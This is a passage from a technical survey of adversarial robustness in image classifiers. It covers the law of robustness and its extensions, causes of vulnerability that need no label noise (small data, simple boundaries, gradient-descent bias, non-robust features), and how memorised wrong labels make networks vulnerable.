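Real image datasets are far from meeting the condition on dimension. With $\delta = 0.05$, $n^2\log(n/\delta)$ is about 35 billion for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions. Chen and colleagues also contrast their result with experiments by Rice and colleagues (2020), in which overfitting during adversarial training made networks less robust on real images.

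### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

The law of robustness covers a much wider range of models, including deep networks. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the maximum rate at which a model's output changes with its input. If a model classifies by the sign of its output and outputs +1 at some input, an attacker has to move that input by at least $1/L$ to change its class.

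Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models with $p$ parameters of reasonable size and $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, with inputs scaled to a typical length of about 1. The training values contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. If a model's average squared error on the training set is at most $\sigma^2 - \epsilon$, it must have fitted some of the noise. Then, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors,

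$$L \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

If a model has about as many parameters as examples, its $L$ must be of order $\sqrt d$, which is 28 for MNIST. To keep $L$ constant, a model needs about $nd$ parameters, which for MNIST's 60,000 training images is 47 million.

The main assumption about the inputs is isoperimetry, which holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. It means that a smooth function is close to its average value on almost all inputs. For labels that are purely random, +1 or −1, the proof goes roughly as follows:

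1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data. Since it is nearly constant on most inputs, it cannot often output both +1 and −1. At least one of these values has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
2. Around half of the training labels require that rare value. The probability that the function fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A model with $p$ parameters can represent many functions, but a finite list of about $e^p$ of them approximates all the rest. The probability that any function on the list fits the labels is at most $e^{p - nd/L^2}$.
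4. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to $L \geq \sqrt{nd/p}$.

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about $nd$ parameters are enough to fit the data smoothly. On a high-dimensional sphere, training inputs are nearly always at least 1 apart, so a model can place a smooth bump at each input, with a height that matches its label. Storing the inputs and their labels takes $n(d+1)$ parameters. A large enough model can therefore fit any amount of label noise and stay smooth.

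But this bump model is useless for prediction, because it outputs zero at any input more than 1 away from every training example, which includes nearly all new inputs. The law relates a model's size to its smoothness and its fit on the training data, not to its accuracy on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke describe the link to adversarial error on test data as an open problem. A large Lipschitz constant does not prove that a model is vulnerable either, because it reflects only the steepest point, and a model that fits the data can still be almost flat on average.

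Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless made a rough comparison with real networks, which they called highly speculative. The images in a dataset may vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. If the effective dimension of MNIST is 15 to 150, the law predicts that a smooth model needs one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a smooth model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion.

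The law depends on noise, because without it a small model might be both smooth and perfectly accurate. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could therefore remove the need for a huge model, and that early stopping had already worked in experiments. On this account, fitting noise is harmless only for models large enough to fit it smoothly.

### Extensions of the law

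Bubeck and Sellke had to limit the size of the parameters, because a single parameter of unlimited precision can encode a huge list of functions. They also built three-layer networks with unbounded parameters that violate the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that the law holds for two-layer networks whatever the size of their weights, up to a logarithmic factor. The result covers ReLU networks, whose output is made of flat pieces joined at creases. A sharp crease makes the function steep on at least one side, and creases in different places cannot cancel out, so a smooth network gains little from enormous weights. With $m$ neurons and $n$ training examples, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, so a smooth fit needs roughly one neuron per example. Shmalo also constructed a smooth interpolating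 network with $2n$ neurons.

The assumption about the inputs matters more. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped isoperimetry and obtained a lower bound on $L$ of order $n^{1/d}$ for arbitrary bounded inputs. This bound is very weak in high dimensions. For CIFAR-10's sample size and input dimension, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers an intermediate case that allows inputs with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The original bound holds as long as the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. Beyond that, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant falls faster as the model grows, and it reaches constant order at about $n\sqrt d$ parameters instead of $nd$. The paper gives an example in which this weaker bound is tight, but only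 for models with hundreds of millions of times as many parameters as examples.

Other extensions change how the law measures fit or robustness. Das and colleagues (2025) extended it from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Unlike the Lipschitz constant, this distance doesn't change when a classifier's scores are rescaled in a way that leaves every prediction the same. They proved that if a classifier has about as many parameters as examples and fits noisy labels, this average distance is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$.

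This version is more relevant to actual attacks. At least half of all inputs must have a differently labelled point within twice the average distance. In a two-class problem, an attacker who can move inputs that far therefore achieves an adversarial error of at least 50%. Under the theorem, the average distance can be large only if the classifier has at least about $nd$ parameters. The proof covers finite sets of classifiers. For infinite sets, von Berg and colleagues use a different measure, based on the classifier's scores.

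*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses the open problem of adversarial error on test data. It proves that if a model fits noisy values exactly, its adversarial squared error is higher on test data than on training data by at least $\sigma^2 - L^2\rho^2$. But even the best possible predictor has an error of $\sigma^2$ on noisy test values, so this gap does not show that fitting the noise made the model more vulnerable.

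### From possible models to trained ones

The case for harmless noise is that, with enough dimensions or parameters, a model can fit wrong labels without becoming vulnerable. The law of robustness allows such models, but training may not find them. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two simplified kinds of network. One, which trains only the last layer on top of random features, remained sensitive to small input changes however large it was, so having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. The other, an approximation to very wide networks with certain activation functions, became robust at about $nd$ parameters, as the law would suggest. For ordinary networks, von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance to the decision boundary grew with network width on MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is encouraging, but it does not separate the effect of fitting noise from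 the other effects of size.

The linear results have a similar gap. Very wide networks behave approximately like linear models during training, and Bartlett and colleagues note that these models can have the many weak directions that benign overfitting requires. However, their theorem assumes that the inputs vary independently along each direction, which these networks violate. Chen and colleagues saw similar trends when they trained two-layer ReLU networks on their simulated data, but they had no proof for networks, and the data consisted of two simple clusters.

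## The case that vulnerability needs no label noise

Training can produce a vulnerable model even when every label is correct. The cause can be too little data, a class boundary too simple for the task, a bias in gradient descent, or reliance on patterns that an attacker can easily change. One such case proves that vulnerability does not require wrong labels, but it doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless. In experiments on real images, wrong labels and these other causes could often both be contributing.

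### An exact fit to too little data

Donhauser and colleagues studied linear regression with no noise in the training values. The true weights $\theta^*$ have length 1, and the inputs are Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. Like Bartlett and colleagues, they used the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. They compared it with ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the training loss and therefore does not fit the data exactly.

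The attacker can move an input by at most $\rho$ in the ℓ2 norm, and only at right angles to the true direction $\theta^*$, so the true value never changes. A model can err by having too little weight along $\theta^*$ or by putting weight on irrelevant directions perpendicular to it. The squared error along $\theta^*$ is $E_\parallel$, and the squared error perpendicular to it is $E_\perp$. Without an attack, the model's average squared error is $E_\parallel + E_\perp$.

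The attacker can exploit only the irrelevant weights. Moving the input by $\rho$ along them shifts the prediction by $\rho\sqrt{E_\perp}$, and the attacker always chooses the sign that makes the existing error larger. Averaged over inputs, the squared error under attack, which Donhauser and colleagues call the robust risk, is

$$E_\parallel + (1+\rho^2)\,E_\perp + \sqrt{\frac{8\rho^2}{\pi}\,E_\perp\,(E_\parallel+E_\perp)}.$$

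At a budget of 0.4, a model with errors of 0.25 along the true direction and 0.25 across it has a standard risk of 0.50 and a robust risk of 0.77. A model with errors of 0.40 and 0.12 has a slightly higher standard risk, 0.52, but a robust risk of only 0.70. A ridge penalty makes this kind of trade by shrinking all the weights, which increases the error along the true direction and reduces the error across it.

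The theorem gives both errors exactly in the limit of large datasets with a fixed ratio of dimensions to examples. With twice as many dimensions as examples, both errors of the interpolating model are 0.25, as in the first case above, and the best ridge penalty lowers its robust risk only from 0.77 to 0.75. With eight times as many dimensions as examples, the interpolating model's robust risk is 1.09, worse than the 1.00 of a model that always predicts zero. The best penalty shrinks the weights almost to zero, and the robust risk is still barely below 1.00. In this setting, ridge regression helps most when there is too little data for either model to predict well.

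Noise cannot be the cause here, because the training values are exact, but it would increase the robust risk. With twice as many dimensions as examples, the formula gives the interpolating model a robust risk of 0.77, which would rise to 1.13 if the training values contained noise with a variance of 0.2.

Donhauser and colleagues also proved a version for linear classifiers trained adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training can itself create label noise. With a budget of 0.1, about 8% of their perturbed training inputs crossed the true class boundary and so had the wrong label. They therefore repeated the analysis with perturbations that never cross the boundary, and an exact fit was still less robust than a penalized one.

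One suggested explanation, supported by simulations, is that training without a penalty spreads the classifier's weight over many input coordinates, because it maximizes the margin of the worst training example. With a penalty, the average margin matters more and the weights stay concentrated on fewer coordinates. The true class depends on only one coordinate, so an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit every other coordinate to which the classifier gives any weight.

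In one simulation, flipping some of the training labels made the unpenalized classifier more robust. With enough wrong labels, no linear classifier could fit every perturbed training example, so training no longer reached the fragile solution. The benefit came from failing to fit the training data, so it doesn't show that fitting noise is harmless. A well-chosen ridge penalty did better than no penalty at every noise level.

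For evidence from real images, Donhauser and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart in MNIST. They first discarded every image that any of three test networks needed more than 100 passes through the data to fit. They then trained on 2,000 of the remaining images. Networks that stopped early were still more accurate under attack than networks trained to convergence. Mislabelled images usually take longer to fit, so the filter probably removed most of them, although it cannot guarantee that every remaining label was right. (Deep networks show a similar loss of robustness late in adversarial training, known as robust overfitting.)

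### Boundaries that are too simple

A classifier can also be vulnerable because its boundary runs too close to the data. Sanyal and colleagues constructed an example in the plane, with inputs spread over small discs. One class occupies discs centred at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on, and the other occupies discs centred at (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) and so on. The classes form parallel diagonal rows that a straight line separates perfectly.

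The centres are about 0.354 from that line. If the discs have a radius of 0.346, the line passes within 0.008 of every disc, and an attacker can push inputs near the edge of a disc across it. A different rule, the parity rule, rounds both coordinates to the nearest whole number, adds them, and predicts one class if the sum is even and the other if it is odd. Its boundary is a staircase that stays at least 0.5 from every centre, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.145 cannot change any prediction.

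Sanyal and colleagues proved that for any budget above 0.02, every straight line that separates the classes has an adversarial error of at least 0.05%. This lower bound is very small, but also loose. The geometry implies that the line midway between the rows has an adversarial error of about 0.4% at a budget of 0.02 and about 14% at 0.145, where the parity rule's error is still zero.

The staircase is statistically no harder to learn than the line, although it looks more complicated. Only two parity rules are possible, one for each way of assigning the classes to odd and even sums, so one labelled example is enough to choose between them. But an ordinary learner does not start with this representation of the inputs. In a similar experiment with coloured blobs, Sanyal and colleagues found that networks drew much simpler boundaries than the nearest neighbour rule, and that these boundaries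 passed closer to the blobs. With clean labels, the nearest neighbour rule was more robust.

If simple boundaries are the problem, more detailed labels might help by forcing a network to separate groups it would otherwise lump together. Sanyal and colleagues tested this on the discs by giving each disc its own class during training and merging the classes afterwards. The resulting network had a wider margin than one trained on the two original classes, but a narrower margin than one trained adversarially.

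They then tried the same approach on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 fine classes grouped into 20 coarse ones. One network trained on the coarse labels. Another trained on the fine labels, and a final layer added up its scores for the fine classes within each coarse class. The second network had lower adversarial error on the coarse classes at every perturbation size tested.

The disc example has no label noise by construction, but some CIFAR-100 labels may be wrong. Every wrong coarse label comes from a wrong fine label, while merging the classes removes some fine-label errors, such as one kind of tree labeled as another. The network trained on fine labels therefore had at least as many wrong labels to fit as the one trained on coarse labels, so fewer wrong labels cannot explain why it was more robust. The experiment supports poor representation as an additional cause of vulnerability,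 but it does not measure how much any wrong labels contributed.

### A bias in gradient descent

The discs show that a simpler learner can fail to find a robust rule even when one exists. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that gradient descent can also fail to find a robust rule, even when the network could easily represent one.

The inputs form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each cluster belongs entirely to one of two classes. The networks have two layers of weights and use ReLU neurons, which output zero until their input exceeds a threshold. Training uses gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

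The proof relies on an earlier result about where such training ends up. Once the training loss is small enough, the weights keep growing, but their direction approaches a solution of the first-order conditions for

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every training example } i,$$

where $N_\theta$ is the network's output and each label $y_i$ is +1 or −1. Roughly speaking, training looks for small weights that classify every example with some room to spare. Frei and colleagues showed that every network that meets these conditions has three properties of interest, or rather two properties and a missed opportunity:

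1. It classifies new inputs correctly with high probability, provided that there are at least about $k\ln^2 d$ training examples.
2. An attacker can change its prediction on nearly every input with an ℓ2 perturbation of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, if both classes have a fair share of the clusters.
3. Another network of the same kind, with only $k$ neurons, is just as accurate but withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

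The robust network has one neuron for each cluster, and each neuron responds only to inputs near its own cluster. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions and 25 tight clusters with exactly perpendicular centres, each 100 from the origin and so about 141 from the others. To change the prediction, an attacker has to move an input by about 71, which is halfway to a cluster of the other class.

A linear classifier that adds up the 25 cluster directions, each with a plus or minus sign for its class, also classifies every centre correctly. But an attacker can change its prediction by shifting an input by 4 against its class along each of the 25 directions. Because the directions are perpendicular, the total distance is only 20 ($4\times\sqrt{25}$). The proof shows that trained ReLU networks, though not linear, have the same weakness. They are sensitive to all $k$ cluster directions, whereas the robust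 network is sensitive to one at a time.

The same perturbation, apart from its sign, works on every input and on every network that this training can produce. Researchers have also found that one perturbation often fools a real network on many images and often fools other networks.

The theorem holds for any number of neurons, so widening the network does not help, even if it then has as many parameters as the law of robustness requires. The result is compatible with the robust linear classifiers of Chen and colleagues because their data has only two clusters. With $k=2$, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is of the same order as $\sqrt d$, so the attacker gains little from combining directions.

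Frei and colleagues exclude label noise completely. They even cap the number of training examples, because an exponentially large sample would include some inputs so far from their own cluster that they fell in a cluster of the other class, which would amount to label noise. (The cap grows faster than any fixed power of $d$, so it is not very restrictive.) The theorem therefore establishes a cause of vulnerability separate from label noise, at least for two-layer networks trained on data with many nearly perpendicular clusters.

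### Features that predict well but break easily

A more general explanation is that fragile patterns in the data are useful, so networks learn them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

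$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0,$$

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if the average is still positive after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation of each input within the budget. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Whether an animal has ears might be a robust feature, while a faint texture that happens to be more common in pictures of cats might be a non-robust one. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it has no reason to avoid the texture.

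To test whether attacks exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set out of adversarial examples:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and perturbed the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class.
3. They replaced the image's label with the target class.
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, unmodified ones.

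To a person, nearly all the new training labels look wrong. An image that still looks like a dog might be labeled "cat". Yet with randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. When the target depended on the original class, so that all dogs received the same wrong label, a network trained this way got 43.7% right.

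This result is hard to explain if attacks only move images into small pockets of error around mislabelled training examples. Moving a dog picture close to another dog picture mislabelled "cat" would teach a new network nothing about real cats, so the perturbations must have contained a pattern that also occurs in ordinary cat pictures.

Some of the accuracy with random targets has another source. A perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and the new network may learn from that feature. In one version of the experiment, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to robust features. This objection is weaker when the target depends on the original class, because the robust features then consistently indicate the wrong class, and a network that relied on them would do badly on ordinary images.

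Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that networks can learn from other kinds of wrongly labelled data, and suggested that the new network was simply copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the effect also occurs between networks with different architectures, which cannot copy each other's weights. They can share features, though, and those features must be useful on ordinary images or the new network would fail there. Under either explanation, the labels in these experiments are wrong in a systematic way, because a trained network's predictions determine how the images change, whereas random label flips contain no information from a trained network.

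In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but kept the labels. For each training image, they adjusted an unrelated image until an adversarially trained network's internal features for the two matched, then gave the adjusted image the training image's label. This was meant to remove the features that network did not use. Ordinary training on the new images produced a partly robust network.

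Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this experiment on CIFAR-10. Under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, training on the altered images instead of the originals raised the accuracy of a network with ordinary training from 3.7% to 42.2%. The altered images kept the labels of the originals, including any wrong ones, so a reduction in label noise cannot explain this gain. At 8/255, a common budget for CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the network trained on the altered images fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network was 61.6% accurate. Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on the altered images had gone back to using non-robust features.

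These experiments show that fragile features contribute to vulnerability on a real dataset. They do not rule out wrong labels as another cause, and Ilyas and colleagues explicitly allow for others.

### Attacks that use no shared features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found adversarial examples that rarely transfer to other networks. He modified PGD to find images that fooled one network but not ten others trained from different random starting weights. With ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, this attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But only 0.8% of the attacks also worked on a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

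The relabelling experiment also failed with these images. A new network trained on them classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% when Nakkiran made the training images with ordinary PGD. The network had learned to give dogs the wrong label they had in training, as a person would from the same data. The perturbations seem to have contained no useful features of the target class. Nakkiran called such examples bugs, and concluded that networks are vulnerable both to bugs and to perturbations that contain useful features.

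Crawford and colleagues measured how common the bugs are in ordinary attacks. For each successful adversarial example, they checked how much the perturbation changed the average output of four other networks, relative to the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near zero means the perturbation fooled the attacked network but barely changed the others' average output. At a budget of 1/255, about 64% of the successful examples scored below 0.1. The share was 40% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. PGD therefore finds many bugs at small budgets, but relies almost entirely on weaknesses that networks share once the budget is large enough.

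The bugs also behave like small, isolated pockets. When Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to examples designed not to transfer, the network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time, compared with only 4.5% for ordinary PGD examples at the same budget. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, cut the bugs' share from 40% to 16% at 3/255. However, accuracy under attack rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%, because the attacker could still exploit the shared weaknesses with perturbations of the same size.

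These measurements cannot show that the bugs are memorized wrong labels and the shared weaknesses are real features, because the networks in each comparison learn from the same CIFAR-10 training set, with the same wrong labels. If several networks fit the same mislabelled picture, they may share the errors around it, and the score would then count those errors as features. The relabelling experiment is better evidence, because it tests whether a network can learn anything about ordinary images from the perturbations. To separate the two causes properly, researchers would need to change the label noise and measure the attacks again.

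### The black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a task that was meant to contain no fragile features. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are either all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus random noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. A simple linear rule can tell the two classes apart even when an attacker changes every value by 0.9.

Nakkiran trained a standard 18-layer network on 10,000 of these images until it was 99.9% accurate on the training set. Changing each pixel value by only 0.01 was enough to fool it on almost every test image. So a network can be extremely vulnerable even when the data has no fragile features.

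But this example doesn't show vulnerability without label noise, because ten per cent of the labels in the task are wrong. Nakkiran says that both the wrong labels and the pixel noise are essential. After one pass through the training data, the network had learned the correct boundary and was robust. It became vulnerable later, as it fitted the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues also noted in their reply that standard networks do not become vulnerable on this task without label noise or overfitting. The example is evidence that label noise is a cause of vulnerability, and against the idea that fragile features explain all of it.

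It also goes beyond what the theorems on noisy interpolation can explain. As with the noisier copies of the two MNIST digits, the mislabelled images were out of the attacker's reach, because the chance that two images of the same colour agree within 0.01 on every pixel value is less than one in $10^{3000}$. Fitting the mislabelled images still left the network vulnerable almost everywhere.

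## Why do wrong labels hurt networks more than the theorem predicts?

Networks trained on ordinary images behave much like those trained on Nakkiran's artificial task of black and white squares. When researchers add wrong labels to MNIST or CIFAR-10, the networks become vulnerable to changes far too small to turn a test image into a mislabelled training image. The theorems on noisy interpolation cover only attacks that reach a mislabelled example, so they miss most of this damage. The usual explanation is that the networks' inductive bias spreads the errors further, although the evidence is still indirect.

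### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Sanyal and colleagues ran the main experiments, starting with the synthetic dataset of two MNIST digits described earlier. They flipped a varying share of the labels, trained a four-layer fully connected network, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at the same ℓ∞ budget of about 0.25.

The flipped labels did harm only when the network fitted them. When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and its test error and adversarial error both stayed low. At a variance of 0.5, it fitted every label. Test error then rose with the share of wrong labels, and adversarial error rose faster. At a variance of 0.3, the network did not fit the wrong labels when there were few of them, and both errors were zero. With more wrong labels, it began to memorize them, and adversarial error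 climbed rapidly while test error stayed very low.

These results support the claim that memorizing wrong labels causes vulnerability. Sanyal and colleagues describe them as in line with their theorem, but the theorem doesn't predict them. The mislabelled copies were already out of reach in the earlier calculation, which assumed far weaker pixel noise than the variance of 0.3 used here, so the network must have made errors well away from the examples it had memorized.

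Sanyal and colleagues plotted the network's activations just before its last layer and found most of the adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training examples. For instance, a perturbed 0 that the network classified as a 1 usually landed near the 0s labelled 1 in training. Two images can therefore be far apart in pixels but close together in the network's internal representation. There were also far fewer adversarial examples at iteration 20, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than at iteration 160, when it had fitted the wrong ones too.

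The experiments on the full MNIST dataset used a network with four convolutional layers and gave random labels to a varying share of the training images. The experiments on CIFAR-10 did the same with three standard architectures, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. In every case, adversarial error rose sharply as the share of random labels grew, while test error rose much more slowly. With DenseNet121 on CIFAR-10, when 10% of the labels were random, adversarial error reached about 80% at a perturbation budget of 0.004, or one brightness level out of 255. When 70% were random, a budget of 0.001 was enough to reach that error.

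This kind of experiment needs small budgets because networks are so vulnerable even without added label noise. At 3/255, the ordinary network that Crawford and colleagues attacked failed on nearly every image, so wrong labels could hardly make it worse. Results at high noise rates also need careful interpretation, because adversarial error includes ordinary test error, and a network trained on mostly random labels makes many ordinary mistakes.

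These architectures date from 2014 to 2016, but newer ones memorize wrong labels too. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) trained vision transformers and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with randomly corrupted labels. They measured how many different directions the training examples pull the last layer's weights in. This number rose while a network was memorizing the wrong labels and fell once it had fitted them. Its peak also grew with the noise, from about 29 with clean labels to 97 when 60% were corrupted. These measurements concern training, so they do not show whether transformers suffer the same jump in adversarial error.

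### How large the gap is

The covering theorem of Paleka and Sanyal requires more training examples than there are balls in the cover. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, each ball is a cube with sides of 0.2, so five fit along each edge of the space of possible images. With 784 pixels, covering the whole space takes $5^{784}$ balls, or about $10^{548}$. (Paleka and Sanyal give a rougher figure of $10^{784}$.) The experiment had about 50,000 training images.

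Real images fill only a small part of that space, so this comparison makes the theorem look weaker than it is. But the cover would still be too large in a much smaller space. With 15 effective dimensions, the low end of Bubeck and Sellke's guess for MNIST, and five balls along each dimension, it would need about 30 billion balls.

Paleka and Sanyal also tested whether any number of dimensions could make the theorem fit the experiments. If the images vary in $k$ dimensions, the number of balls is proportional to $1/\rho^k$, and the required sample size is roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\rho^k)$. For a fixed training set and a fixed adversarial error, $\eta\rho^k$ should then stay the same. The two DenseNet121 results, both at 80% adversarial error, give

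$$0.7 \times 0.001^k = 0.1 \times 0.004^k, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{\log 7}{\log 4} \approx 1.4.$$

Photographs of animals and vehicles vary in more than 1.4 ways. If they varied in ten, quadrupling the budget should have offset a millionfold cut in the noise rate, but in the experiment it offset only a sevenfold cut. The calculation is crude because it attributes all of the 80% to attacks on memorized noise. Still, the budget seems to matter far less in practice than a covering argument implies.

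A dense region of data can reduce the sample size, as in the earlier example of a large cube with a minority of the inputs packed into one corner. To guarantee an adversarial error of $r$ with as few examples as possible, one would look for the region $C$ that minimizes

$$\frac{N(C)\,\log N(C)}{\mu(C)} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mu(C) \geq 4r,$$

with $N$ and $\mu$ defined as before. Nobody knows whether this problem is tractable in general, but for CIFAR-10 it is easy to see what a useful answer would require. Suppose we want to guarantee an adversarial error of just 20%, with 95% confidence, from 50,000 images with 10% label noise. The region must then contain 80% of the images, and the theorem allows only about 60 balls to cover it. At a budget of 0.004, two images in the same ball can differ by no more than one brightness level at any pixel. CIFAR-10 would have to consist mostly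 of 60 pictures, repeated with invisible variations.

### Why a sharper proof would not close it

A cleverer proof could not reduce the number of examples the theorem needs if the theorem is to cover every data distribution and every interpolating classifier. Paleka and Sanyal showed this by constructing a case in which a classifier fits an exponentially large noisy training set and is still robust.

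The inputs are spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The true class depends only on whether the first coordinate, $x_1$, is above 1/2. The training set has $m = 1.01^d$ examples, with any label noise rate below 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget $\rho$ below 1/4. The classifier gives each training example its training label, even if that label is wrong, and classifies every other input correctly.

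An input is vulnerable only if it is within $\rho$ of a training example or within $\rho$ of the true boundary. Two points on the sphere are within $\rho$ of each other when their inner product is at least $1-\rho^2/2$. Because the sphere looks the same from every direction, the probability of this is the same as the probability that $x_1$ is at least $1-\rho^2/2$. Adding up over the training examples gives

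$$R_{\mathrm{adv},\rho} \;\leq\; m\,\Pr\!\left[x_1 \geq 1-\tfrac{\rho^2}{2}\right] + \Pr\!\left[x_1 \geq \tfrac12-\rho\right].$$

In high dimensions, both events are extremely rare. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt d$. Both events require $x_1$ to be above 1/4, which has probability at most about $e^{-d/40}$. Since $1.01^d$ is less than $e^{d/80}$, the adversarial error is at most about $e^{-d/80} + e^{-d/40}$, which goes to zero as $d$ grows. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the classifier could fit about 19 trillion noisy examples with an adversarial error below one in a quadrillion.

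The true classification task here is trivial because nearly all inputs belong to one class, and almost none have $x_1$ above 1/2. This doesn't weaken the result, which is about the harm from wrong labels. Random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart, so an attacker with a budget of 1/4 almost never finds a mislabelled point.

A theorem that predicts vulnerability from realistic amounts of data must therefore assume more about the data or the classifier. The classifier in this construction is correct right up to each mislabelled example, unlike real networks. Paleka and Sanyal concluded that the missing factor is probably inductive bias.

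### Errors that spread off the data

They illustrated the idea with a two-dimensional model. The inputs all lie along a horizontal line, but the attacker can also move them up or down. A classifier fits each wrong label with a T-shaped region. The stem is infinitely thin and touches the line only at the mislabelled example. The head sits just above the line, within the attacker's reach, and may be very wide. Any input underneath the head is vulnerable, because a small upward push moves it into the wrong class.

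In the earlier example of a line from 0 to 10 with one wrong label at 4, suppose the region the classifier mislabels is shaped like a T. Its stem meets the line only at 4, and its head runs parallel to the line from 2 to 6 at a height of 0.3. An adversary with the same budget of 0.5 can now push any input between 2 and 6 into the head, so adversarial error rises from 10% to at least 40%. Test error is still zero because ordinary inputs lie on the line, where the classifier is wrong only at the single point 4.

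For a line of length $W$ and heads that extend a distance $\gamma$ to either side, the expected adversarial error is at least roughly $2\gamma m\eta/W$, up to a maximum of one half. It is at most $2\rho m\eta/W$ for a classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled points. The number of training examples needed is only on the order of $1/\eta$, enough to include a few wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal state the theorem as a constant lower bound on adversarial error, but their proof gives a bound proportional to $\gamma$, which is constant only if the heads cover a fixed share of the line.

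This model would explain why the budget matters so little. Once an attacker can reach the heads, a larger budget adds hardly any vulnerable inputs, whereas each new wrong label adds a whole T. However, the theorem assumes the T shapes and doesn't explain why a network would produce them.

Paleka and Sanyal sampled 50 points in three dimensions and labelled them by whether the first coordinate was above 0.5. The third coordinate barely varied. After flipping 10% of the labels, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons until it fitted every point. An attacker who could move points by up to 0.04, but only within the plane where the third coordinate is zero, could change the prediction only in small discs around the mislabelled points. But when they shifted the whole plane by 0.04 along the third coordinate, the network put almost all of it in one class, and when they shifted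 it 0.04 the other way, the network put almost all of it in the other class. An attacker who could also move points along the third coordinate could therefore change the prediction at nearly every point in the plane. The result held across three samples of the data, though each had only 50 points, far fewer than CIFAR-10.

A linear model can have the same weakness. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak directions, the weights that absorb the label noise barely affect predictions on new inputs, because ordinary inputs vary little in those directions. But an attacker can move an input further along those weights than ordinary variation would, and a move of 0.1 is enough to change the prediction by a full noise value.

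Researchers often describe image data as lying near a manifold, a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The T model puts adversarial examples just off this surface. Paleka and Sanyal argue that wide heads are natural because networks draw detailed boundaries near the data and vary more smoothly elsewhere. They cite *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), in which Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues found large, uniform decision regions around images with shuffled or random pixels. One network classified all the random-pixel images they tried as birds. Somepalli and colleagues also proved that any network whose output changes smoothly enough must give nearly the same output on almost all random-pixel images. But such images are much further from real photographs than any attacker is allowed to go, so these results are weak evidence about how networks behave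 one or two brightness levels away from a photograph.

### Whether a model can bend around one example

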